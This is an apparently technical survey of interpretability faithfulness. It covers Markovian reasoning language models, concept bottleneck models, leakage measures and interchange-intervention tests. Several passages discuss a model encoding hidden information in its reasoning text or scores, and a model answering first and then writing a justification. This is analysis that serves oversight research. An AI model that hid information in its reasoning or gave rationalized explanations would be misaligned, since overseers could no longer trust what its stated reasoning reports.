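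The addition task is an exception. Replacing 20% of the characters eliminated roughly half of the correct answers in both models. On average, damage hurt the control's performance slightly more, even though the control still had access to the numbers in the question. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the contradiction between intact numbers and garbled sums may have made the task harder for the control. Either way, a model with an open bypass can depend on its text as much as a model without one, and an experimenter could not have told from these results alone which model had the closed graph.

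### Descriptions between an image and its label

The same design can work for images if the channel is a written description. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024) starts with a captioning model, which describes a photograph in words, and trains it together with a classifier that reads the description. One term of the loss rewards correct labels, and a second keeps the descriptions close to the original captioner's.

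Despite the name, the standard version lets information bypass the text, because the classifier also receives a numerical encoding of the image. How much accuracy this encoding adds depends on the captioner. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a version built on the captioner BLIP was right 67.83% of the time with the image encoding and 18.26% from text alone. With a larger model, LLaVA-v1.6 built on Vicuna 7B, the figures were 74.42% and 73.73%. Once the captioner could write good enough descriptions, removing the image encoding reduced accuracy very little.

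Yamaguchi and Nishida also replaced the descriptions in the BLIP version for the 200 bird species. Accuracy fell from 80.99% to 44.42% with random tokens and rose to 82.21% with descriptions written by people. They conclude that the prediction depends largely on the explanation. But guessing among 200 species would give about 0.5%, and random tokens contain no information about the bird, so the classifier must have got the rest of its 44.42% from the image encoding. The experiment suggests that the classifier uses the text, but it also shows that the classifier can identify many of the birds without it.

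*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) removes the image encoding. A frozen captioner writes several descriptions of each image. A program then replaces the names of classes and broader groups with a neutral phrase such as "the object", and a text classifier predicts the label from the edited descriptions. This system reached 76.92% on the bird photographs and 73.90% on ImageNet.

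To test edits, Cagliyan and colleagues took the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong and added a phrase associated with the correct class to each description. Accuracy on these birds rose from 41.7% to 55.5%, with similar gains on flowers and on small photographs of everyday objects. This confirms that the classifier responds to the wording, but the test was easy because they had chosen phrases whose deletion from training captions lowered the classifier's score for the correct class. The result is little evidence of whether the phrases already in a caption explain the classifier's prediction.

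### Agreement, validity and the residual route

Madsen and colleagues want to build in more than the route. Their definition of faithfulness has two conditions, which apply to a chosen family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. The first, agreement, requires that

|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ.

Here ℓ_y is the model's score for the output token y, Δℓ_y is the change observed after an intervention, and Δ̂ℓ_y is the change that the explanation predicts without running the altered model. The second condition, validity, requires that training included such interventions or explicitly prepared the model for the states they produce. This is meant to exclude off-distribution edits.

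Their language model, Steerling-8B, achieves agreement by addition. Just before the output layer, it splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is the combined contribution of 33,732 named concepts. The second, û, comes from about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself. The third, ε = h − k̂ − û, is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions. Suppose a named concept has an activation of 0.8 and each unit of activation adds 2 to the score for "goal". The explanation implies that deleting the concept's contribution will lower the score by 1.6, which is exactly how much it falls.

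However, ε goes from the hidden state to the output without passing through any concept, so the graph is open. Substituting the definition of ε into the equation gives h̄ = h, which means the output layer receives the same vector it would receive with no concept layer. The sum is therefore exact by construction, even for a badly chosen list of concepts. The prediction of 1.6 assumes that the experimenter holds ε at its old value when making the edit. If the program recalculated ε after the edit, the residual would cancel the whole change and the score would not move.

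Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a smaller model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and the model became worse at predicting text. They kept the residual but discouraged the model from using it, partly by randomly blanking some of it during training. By their measure, concepts supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output after the second stage of training, and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions, with the rest coming through the residual. The measure counts both named and unnamed concepts, so the share from concepts that a reader can look up may be considerably lower.

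Madsen and colleagues' steering experiments show why validity matters. To push the model's writing towards a concept, they added that concept's direction to the hidden state at several layers. After the first stage of training, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the push, and the quality of the writing suffered. They blame both problems on the model not having been steered during training.

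They then added four short phases of training with steering. In a comparison of two otherwise identical runs, these phases raised the quality of steered text from 0.989 to 1.139 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the presence of the intended concept from 1.208 to 1.244. But the loss in those phases directly rewarded the model for activating a concept wherever the program had added its direction. The model may therefore respond well to steering because it was trained to, even if it relies less on the concept without steering.

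### Whether the receiver listens

Even a perfectly closed graph does not force the receiver to use the channel. A receiver that gives the same answer to every question satisfies P(Y | M, X) = P(Y | M). Researchers in emergent communication, who train artificial agents to cooperate and let them develop their own signals, have faced a similar problem.

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening, which people often confuse. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which the payoff depends on both agents' moves. In some cases, an agent's messages predicted its own next move but had no effect on its partner. The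 messages looked like communication partly because the same hidden layers produced both the message and the move.

To measure listening, they propose the causal influence of communication (CIC). The experimenter sets the message to each possible value m and records the probability of each action a by the receiver. Writing do(m) for a message that the experimenter has set, and p(m) for the probability that the sender would choose it,

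CIC = Σ_m Σ_a p(m) p(a | do(m)) log [p(a | do(m)) / p(a)],

where p(a) = Σ_m p(m) p(a | do(m)). The experimenter averages the result over many situations. If the sender uses two messages equally often and the receiver always goes left after one and right after the other, the CIC is one bit. If the receiver acts the same way after both, it is zero.

Removing the channel and seeing whether the reward falls is a simpler test, but the reward can fall even when the messages carry no information. Suppose a receiver can see a number o, either 0 or 1, and must say "yes" if it is 1 and "no" if it is 0. It says "yes" when m + o exceeds 1.5, where m is its partner's message. The partner always sends m = 1, so the receiver is always right, although the message tells it nothing. If an experimenter blanks the message by setting it to 0, the total never exceeds 1.5, so the receiver always says "no" and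 is right only half the time. The reward halves because the receiver's rule relies on m being 1, but the CIC is zero because the partner never sends anything else.

Something similar may account for part of the fall that Yamaguchi and Nishida saw with random tokens. Those strings had a perplexity of about 4,600 under GPT-2, compared with 167 for the normal descriptions. The classifier had trained on sentences, so gibberish may have disrupted its use of the image as well as removing the description. Swapping in a fluent description of a different bird would be a fairer test. It would also be closer to what CIC measures, which gives weight only to messages that the sender might really send.

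In a closed system, ordinary accuracy already provides some evidence that the receiver uses the message. The channel is the receiver's only source of information about the input, so setting a message by intervention affects the output in the same way as receiving that message normally. If p(m) is the frequency of each message across all inputs, CIC therefore equals the mutual information I(M; Y), which is at least I(X; Y), the information that the output carries about the input. A Markovian model that answers 79.9% of ARC questions correctly must be using something in its text, because it could not reach that accuracy by always giving the same answer.

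The receiver's accuracy does not show which part of the text it uses. In one sample from Viteri and colleagues, the trained model adds 15 numbers one at a time, reaches 761, and then writes that the answer is 761. The receiver could copy that last number and ignore the earlier sums. An experimenter could test this by changing an intermediate sum but not the final statement, and then changing the final statement but not the sums.

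In the damage tests on ARC, cutting text from the start lowered the Markovian model's score by 43.9 points more than the control's, while cutting from the end lowered it by only 6.9 points more. The model may give its answer early and use the remaining words to justify it. Or it may begin by restating the question, and the tests do not show which explanation is right.

Poor accuracy is harder to interpret. When Viteri and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B in the same way, its accuracy rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0% to 0.5% on addition. The sender and receiver were connected in the same way for both tasks. On addition, the sender may have written wrong sums, or the receiver may have failed to use correct ones. Giving the receiver correct working written by someone else would help show which happened.

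### What the contents mean

The graph also does not determine what the channel's contents mean. Yamaguchi and Nishida trained one version of their model without the term that keeps descriptions close to normal captions. For a photograph of a flycatcher, it wrote a long row of 2s, yet it still identified 61.94% of birds correctly. The 2s may have carried no information, since this version had access to the image encoding. But even a closed system could in principle use a private code, and a proof that all the information passed through the text would not help a person read it.

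Freezing the sender removes one incentive to develop such a code. In Cagliyan and colleagues' system, the classifier's errors never affect how the captioner writes. They describe the design as free of leakage by construction, but the design cannot guarantee this. Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment also used a sender that had finished training, and its scores still carried information that their labels did not convey. Similarly, a captioner that has recognised the bird can still choose words that usually accompany the species' name, even if the name is removed from the caption.

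Viteri and colleagues tested whether their model was using a private code by giving its texts to other models. As Llama's training on GSM8K progressed, its texts also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 for predicting the correct answers. They argue that GPT-2, which is much smaller and older, could not decode a sophisticated hidden message. This is good evidence that the useful information is in ordinary language, but weaker evidence that the reasoning steps matter, because a text that only stated the correct answer would also help the other models.

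Training makes the text sufficient for predicting the answer, but the researchers acknowledge that the model could still work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. They consider this unlikely because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it starts to write, and each further token gives it another pass through the network. This argument is persuasive for adding 15 numbers. The original model almost never got the total right, and the trained model succeeds by writing down a running total, so much of the computation probably happens in the written steps. A different argument applies to continuing a Wikipedia article, since a text of 50 tokens has no room to spell out the next 100. Neither argument helps much with a multiple-choice science question, because the model may know the answer as soon as it has read the question, and 50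 tokens are more than enough to state it and add a plausible reason.

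## The case for testing what the channel carries

Many researchers who study concept bottleneck models argue that a test of faithfulness has to examine the values inside a channel, even when every route around it is closed, because those values can carry information beyond what their labels describe.

### A message in the second decimal

Suppose a classifier must tell male summer tanagers from male northern cardinals. The two species are equally common in its data, and all the birds have red wings. The classifier's only concept is "red wing". The sender gives every tanager a score of 0.71 and every cardinal 0.79, and the receiver answers "cardinal" if the score is above 0.75. A person correctly reads both scores as "red wing". The classifier is always right, and nothing bypasses the channel. But a red wing can't be the reason for either answer, since all the birds have one, and the receiver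 is instead telling the species apart by the second decimal of the score.

Swapping the whole channel between inputs does not expose information hidden in the value, because that information is copied too. If an experimenter copies 0.79 from a cardinal into the run on a tanager, the answer changes to "cardinal", as it should if the answer depends on the channel. In a closed system, however, the receiver gives the same output for a copied value as it gave in the source run, so the swap succeeds with any code.

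The swap would count as a failure if the experimenter had predicted its result from the labels, because exchanging "red wing" for "red wing" should change nothing. That prediction requires knowing which photographs share a label. The experimenter can use the same knowledge more directly by setting the concept to its annotated value. Both birds then get a score of 1, the receiver calls both cardinals, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A score of exactly 1 may be off-distribution for this receiver, but that does not explain the fall, because the receiver would give the same answer for both species at any single value.

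In the digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, where training did not reward leakage, the score for "is a four" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the main direction in which the images vary. That position is enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

Joint training also encourages concept scores to carry extra information, especially if the list of concepts is too short. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two are true, and then left out the third concept. The first two concepts determine the label when they agree, but when they differ, it depends on the third. Predicting the label from the first two alone gives an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the probability of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A jointly trained model with only those two scores reached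 0.999. Each score also carried information about the missing concept, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures. Concept-task leakage (CTL) compares what a predicted concept ĉ_i reveals about the label y with what the true concept c_i reveals:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

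H(y) is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the concepts. With two equally common labels, H(y) is 1 bit. If the true concept carries 0.3 bits about the label and the predicted one carries 0.5, the leakage is (0.5 − 0.3)/1 = 0.2. In the red bird example, the true concept carries no information about the label and the score carries the whole bit, so the leakage is 1.

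Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

Some link between concepts is normal, since birds with red wings often have red tails. The second term subtracts it.

Small differences in these definitions can change the result. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) divides both terms of ICL by the entropies of the predicted concepts. Suppose the true concepts have 1 bit of entropy each and share 0.2 bits, while the predicted ones have 2 bits each and share 0.4. The formula from Parisini and colleagues gives 0.4/2 − 0.2/1 = 0, but the other version gives (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1.

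CTL can also be zero when there is leakage, because it subtracts one total from another. A score may lose 0.1 bits of the concept's own information through prediction errors and gain 0.1 bits of other information, so the two cancel. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) avoids this by using I(y; ĉ | c), the information the predicted concepts add about the label once all the true concepts are known.

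A low leakage score is not evidence that the receiver uses the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model scores so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that were almost equally accurate on concepts and labels. They gave each model's receiver the true concepts and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a new receiver trained on true concepts. λ is again the weight placed on predicting the concepts correctly during training.

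| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D shapes | λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |
| 2D shapes | λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| 2D shapes | λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Table of numbers | Scores are probabilities | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Table of numbers | Scores have no fixed scale | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |

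Both models in the first pair predict every concept and label correctly, but one fails badly when it receives the correct concepts in a standard form. Its receiver had learned to depend on details that are not in the annotations.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The shortfall is a one-sided test. Parisini and colleagues treat a large shortfall as proof of leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, but a small one does not rule leakage out, because a receiver that performs well on true concepts may still use hidden details when it gets predicted ones. The test is even less useful for concept embedding models, where correcting a concept selects one of two vectors that the sender has computed from the image, and anything hidden in that vector remains after the correction.

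Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear receiver for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. Designers often choose a linear receiver because people can read its weights. But if the weights can't express the true relationship, training can encode the missing part in the scores, where nobody can read it.

### Penalising the excess

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the receiver gets it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts provide no information about the label. A receiver that used the exact scores was highly accurate, which only leakage could explain. Rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. But a long list of rounded answers can still leak information collectively. Mahinpei and colleagues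 found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. Standard training requires each score z_j to predict its concept c_j, but does not require it to exclude other information. Although the connections form a bottleneck, a single score could in principle encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

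Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, also minimises I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that a score carries about the image beyond what its concept explains. If this quantity is zero, two birds that both have red wings get scores from the same distribution, whatever their species. It is hard to calculate directly, so they train the sender to make each score predictable from its concept. For yes-or-no concepts, the loss is, up to constants,

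L = L_label + β Σ_j L_concept,j + γ Σ_j (f_j(x) − t_j)².

Here f_j(x) is the sender's score before any noise, and the target t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The last term pulls all red-winged birds towards the same value, and the noise would hide a remaining difference as small as 0.08. The targets also make hand edits safer, because training has prepared the receiver for the value an experimenter uses when setting a concept to 3.

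To measure what was left, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known features of the images from the list of concepts. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about those features the scores would remove for someone who already knew the concepts. The table compares a standard model with one trained under a strong penalty (high γ).

| Images | Hidden information, standard | Hidden information, penalised | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, penalised |
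|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows are good evidence for their diagnosis. The listed concepts contain little information about an object's shape, so a model that relied on them alone would usually be wrong. The standard models were almost never wrong, so most of their success came from information outside the labels. They even retained information about features irrelevant to the answer, such as the scene's orientation. The penalty removed this irrelevant information at every strength tested.

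A low estimate of hidden information rules out only the hidden content that the experimenter looked for. On Shapes3D, a weaker penalty cut the estimate from 18.1% to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. The estimate covers only the colours of the floor and wall, and the scores may have encoded the object's shape itself.

On CIFAR-10 the penalty achieved very little. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that highly varied images need a more capable sender. The sender's accuracy may also matter, since it predicted every concept correctly on the two sets of artificial images but only about 85% of them on CIFAR-10. When a concept can't be predicted with certainty, the squared penalty pushes the sender's score towards a value between −3 and 3 that reflects how likely the concept is. That value varies from image to image, and this kind of variation leaked information in the digit experiment.

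Moreau and colleagues instead add a smooth estimate of CTL to the training loss. They square the difference between predicted and true information, so the loss also penalises scores that carry too little information. They report much less leakage with only a small drop in accuracy. But as with interchange intervention training, a good CTL value is weaker evidence when the model was trained to achieve it.

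### Wrong concepts without leakage

Removing hidden information does not ensure that a label is correct. This matters most for post-hoc concept bottleneck models. To build one, designers freeze a trained network, learn a projection from its activations to concept scores, and train a new receiver on those scores. Few datasets come with concept labels for the task at hand, so designers usually learn the projection from other images or have a vision-language model label the images.

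*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) defines a projection as faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the images people will use it on. This definition covers what the scores mean, not how the receiver uses them. The paper tests faithfulness on artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, which the model had to sort into 36 classes. Besides the trained receiver, it uses a fixed rule that maps true concepts to the correct classes. The rule interprets each score as a measure of the concept it is labelled with, as a person would.

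| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained receiver | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained receiver is perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the labels are right. In the last row, the fixed rule barely beats guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time. The 85% figure for concepts is misleading because most concepts are absent from any one picture, and the detector rarely reported these as present.

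The second row shows that errors in the labels do little harm if they are random. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for a common type of linear projection, training on imperfect labels still finds the best projection if

E[δ_k(x) · f_j(x)] = 0

for every concept k and every activation j of the frozen network, where δ_k(x) is the error in the label and E is the average over images. Random mistakes cancel out. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the errors line up with activations that respond to water, and the projection learns "water" under the name "boat".

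They also replaced the projection with random directions, which have no meaning. As the number of directions grew, accuracy approached that of the original network, and models with real concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size. Recovering the activations from random directions is like solving simultaneous equations. If the activations vary in only m independent ways, m random measurements are generally enough, and the receiver can then do whatever the original network did.

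Random directions are an extreme case of leakage, but scores can also be wrong without leakage. NICC, a measure of leakage, is zero when the fixed rule is applied to the scores, even for the projection learned from very different images. This is true by definition, because the rule can use only the stated concepts, so it is more a logical distinction than a discovery about trained models. Experiments showed the opposite case, leakage through correct scores. The projection in the first row made no concept errors, yet NICC was 0.56 for its trained receiver, which was using extra information in the scores.

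### Where a score comes from

A score can match its annotation, carry nothing extra, and still come from the wrong part of the image. If nearly every bird with a red head also has red wings, a sender can judge the wing by looking at the head. Setting "red wing" to its annotated value will not reveal this, because the score is already correct. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, devised three tests that change the input and observe the score:

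- Locality leakage holds the relevant region fixed and searches for the change elsewhere in the image that moves the score most. The result is the average over concepts of max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|, where x′ is the altered image.
- Locality intervention compares the image with real images that have the same value for the concept, and takes the largest difference in score.
- Locality masking covers either the relevant region or the region of an unrelated concept, and compares the effects on the score.

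The simplest images contained triangles and squares whose shapes were independent of one another, so the models had no correlation to exploit. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly, but changes outside the relevant region could still move scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks.

The masking test is more favourable to the seven-layer network. Covering the relevant shape moved its scores by 0.50, while covering an unrelated one moved them by only 0.05. Both results can be true because the first test searches for the most damaging pixels, including combinations that no camera would produce. It therefore shows what could mislead the sender rather than what the sender normally uses.

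Masking exposed a clearer problem on real birds, where covering the relevant body part moved the scores by 0.113 and covering an unrelated part moved them by almost as much, 0.107. In one photograph, the model still predicted the colour of a tail after the researchers had covered it. They conclude that such models infer the tail's colour from the head or body. Training on more varied combinations of concepts helped with the second test. With half of the available combinations, the largest difference between images that shared a concept fell to 0.14 for the birds and 0.06 for the artificial shapes.

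This is a different failure from leakage for someone who wants to know why a model chose a species. The receiver may use "red tail" exactly as the label suggests, but the statement "the model saw a red tail" is false.

### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage would make many concept-based models useless. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model can't reliably identify reptiles without a concept such as "scales", and designers rarely know in advance every concept they will need. When the list is incomplete, I(Y; X | C) is above zero, meaning that the image contains information about the label that the concepts do not, and an accurate model needs that information.

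The paper therefore distinguishes benign leakage. Each concept's representation must divide into a part C̄_i, which a person changes when correcting the concept, and a remainder R_i. Two conditions apply:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders supply what the concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). Given everything else, the editable part adds as much about the label as the true concept would.

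The score of 0.71 or 0.79 would not qualify as benign leakage, because it has no separate remainder and correcting it destroys the hidden message. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalises wrong labels after the program has set every concept to its annotated value. The receiver then has to use the corrected concepts along with any other information it has. There is no proof that this produces localisation, but the argument is that using the editable parts is simpler than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere, and that training tends to find simpler solutions.

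The main experiment used two models and a bird dataset with only 22 concepts. The first model had 500 extra unlabelled activations alongside its concept scores and was trained with the new term. The second was an independent bottleneck without the extra activations.

| | Independent bottleneck | 500 extra activations |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

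The larger model also responded well to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each receiver, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same in both models. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.01. These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. It sometimes does, since several leaky models in the paper hardly responded to corrections until training included the new term.

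The experiment is weaker evidence about hidden content in the scores, because its extra information travels through a side-channel of separate activations. The overlap in weights also leaves out the combined effect of 500 smaller weights, and a gain of almost 26 points suggests that this effect is large. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes the intermediate position that controlled leakage about the task can be useful when concepts are incomplete, but leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

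A model may respond well to corrections because of leakage. Parisini and colleagues describe "alignment leakage" in concept embedding models, which receive corrections during training. Such a model can learn to encode more information about the species in the vector for a concept's correct value than in the vector for the wrong one. A correction then improves the answer partly because it selects the more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means. This objection does not apply to the model with 500 extra activations, because its concept scores are single numbers.

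Espinosa Zarlenga finally argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with incomplete concepts even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The claim about incomplete concepts is true of why the bird belongs to its species, but not of why the model gave its answer. A model whose receiver gets only yes-or-no concepts may be wrong more than half the time, but those concepts and the receiver's weights fully explain every answer it gives.

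## Does intervening on the channel rule out a bypass?

A single edit to the channel cannot rule out a bypass, but a complete set of swaps can provide a stronger test. Across the set, the rest of the system takes many values while the channel's value stays fixed, so if the rest had any net influence on the output, at least one prediction would fail.

### What a complete set of swaps proves

If we cut a network at the depth of the channel, its output on input x is h(M(x), R(x)), where M(x) is what the channel holds, R(x) is everything else that crosses the cut, and h is the computation after the cut. An explanation that mentions only the channel implies that the output is g(M(x)) for some function g.

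A channel swap takes M from the source s and leaves R as it was on the base b. The network outputs h(M(s), R(b)), and the explanation predicts g(M(s)). Suppose an experimenter tries every pair from a set of inputs T, and the prediction is always right:

h(M(s), R(b)) = g(M(s)) for all b and s in T.

The base b appears on the left of this equation but not on the right. With the source fixed, going through all the bases gives R every value it has on T, and the output never moves. Therefore

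h(M(s), R(b)) = h(M(s), R(b′)) for all b, b′ and s in T,

which means that R as a whole has no net effect on the output for any tested input.

In a complement test, the experimenter runs the network on s, keeps the channel at M(s), copies all of R from b, and checks that the output stays the same. This puts the network in the state (M(s), R(b)), the same state that the channel swap produces with b as the base and s as the source. The expected output is also the same in both tests, provided the explanation is right about ordinary runs. So once someone has tried every channel swap, swapping the whole of R provides no new information.

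Four very small networks illustrate what this test catches and misses. Each takes one bit as input and copies it to M, R1 and R2. The explanation is that the output equals M, which is true of all four networks without intervention. The table gives the number of base and source pairs, out of four, for which the output matches the explanation's prediction.

| What the network outputs | Swap M | Swap R1 and R2 together | Swap R1 alone |
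|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| R1 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| M AND R1 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| M + R1 − R2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The network that outputs R1 ignores the channel, yet it scores 50%. It passes whenever the base and the source have the same answer, because the explanation then predicts no change. A total bypass can score even higher when the answers are unbalanced. If 90% of inputs have the answer "yes", it scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Counting only the pairs for which the explanation predicts a change would reduce its score to zero.

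The last network passes every channel swap because R1 and R2 cancel whenever they come from the same input. Swapping R1 alone prevents this cancellation and gives the wrong output in two of the four cases. Whether this counts as a bypass depends partly on the definition, because information about the input travels outside the channel but affects the output only if something disturbs one of the two routes.

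Testing the other parts one at a time can't replace swapping the channel, though. Suppose a fifth network outputs the majority vote of M, R1 and R2. Swapping R1 or R2 alone never changes the output, because the other two copies outvote it. But swapping the channel alone doesn't change the output either, so it gives the predicted output in only two of four cases.

### What escapes the test

The proof assumes that the experimenter swaps the whole channel, tries all pairs, and compares each output with a definite prediction. Several things can get past a test, some of them even when it meets all these conditions:

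- **Cancelling and backup routes.** Cancelling routes have no net effect, as in the fourth network. A backup route may come into use only when the main one is damaged, and a swap replaces one working value with another, so it may never trigger the backup.
- **Untested inputs.** The result covers only values of M and R that occur on inputs in T. A classifier could rely on its channel for every test photograph and on something else for photographs taken at night.
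- **Rare triggers.** If a bypass matters for one pair in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 pairs will miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.
- **Tests that ask only whether the output changes.** Suppose a network outputs M + R1, so that its ordinary outputs are 0 and 2. Swapping in a different value of M always changes the output, but always to 1, when an explanation based on M alone predicts 0 or 2. Half of the output comes from R1, and only a comparison with the predicted value reveals it.

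### InterpBench and strict training

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) showed that trained networks can have perfect swap scores while parts outside the explanation still affect the output. The networks were small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The nodes tested were attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately.

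Gupta and colleagues began with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights. A compiled network certainly runs its program, but most of its weights are zero, so it looks nothing like a trained one. They therefore used compiled networks as the high-level models and trained more ordinary transformers to match them, using interchange intervention training (IIT). The new transformers had extra attention heads that corresponded to nothing in the program. All of them reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on validation data.

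The researchers then swapped each node separately and recorded how often the answer became wrong. In the IIT models, many unaligned nodes had large effects. The explanation leaves these nodes out, and ordinary IIT never swaps them.

This doesn't contradict the proof. IIT swaps one variable of the explanation at a time, whereas the proof needs swaps of the whole channel. The proof also concerns parts beside the channel, and an unaligned node can come after it. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 and its only aligned node is m = x. Two later nodes compute r1 = m and r2 = m + 2, and the output is m + r1 + r2. Every swap of m gives the predicted result because r1 and r2 change with it. Swapping r1 alone gives a wrong answer, but all its information came through m, so there is no bypass. The explanation is still incomplete because it leaves out r1 and r2, which help compute the output.

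An experimenter can tell a real bypass from a node that is merely downstream of the channel by holding the channel fixed, changing the input, and letting everything after the channel recompute. A downstream node such as r1 keeps its old value, while a bypass carries the new input to the output. Gupta and colleagues measured effects one node at a time, which does not distinguish the two cases.

Their remedy, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), adds a loss for swaps of unaligned nodes:

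L_strict = Σ_{b,s} Loss(y_b, IntInv(N_θ, b, s, V)).

V is an unaligned node chosen at random, and y_b is the correct answer for the base. The network therefore learns to give the same answer wherever V's value comes from. Training continued until IIA and the corresponding strict score both reached 100% on validation data. The strict score is the share of swaps of unaligned nodes that leave the output unchanged. After training, swapping any unaligned node changed at most 9% of outputs in the 16 main models, and in most of them it changed none.

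Because the training included swaps, Gupta and colleagues also tried two kinds of ablation not used in training. The table gives the largest effect of any unaligned node for five of the tasks.

| Task | Value from another input | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens so far that are "x" | 9% | 9% | 43% |
| Share of opening minus closing tokens | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| List the unique tokens | 4% | 4% | 11% |
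| Count words by length | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Detect spam | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Setting a node to zero made at least one unaligned node look important in 8 of the 16 models. In the spam detector, zeroing the aligned part changed no answers, while zeroing an unaligned node changed 10% of them, the reverse of the expected result.

Most of the effects of zeroing unaligned nodes are probably not evidence of a bypass. The strict loss lets an unaligned node contribute a constant, which carries no information about the input, but zeroing it can still change the output. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the unaligned nodes with large effects under zeroing varied very little, although they could not explain a few others, including an MLP in the word-counting model.

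The result of replacing many nodes at once is harder to dismiss. When the researchers replaced all the unaligned nodes with their averages, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. The 63% came from a model that only had to copy its input, and intervening on any single unaligned node in that model had changed no more than 1% of answers. Replacing a constant node with its average would change nothing, so some of these nodes probably vary and jointly affect the output. But as the researchers point out, a combination of many averages can also be off-distribution. Some of the nodes may also be passing on information from the aligned ones.

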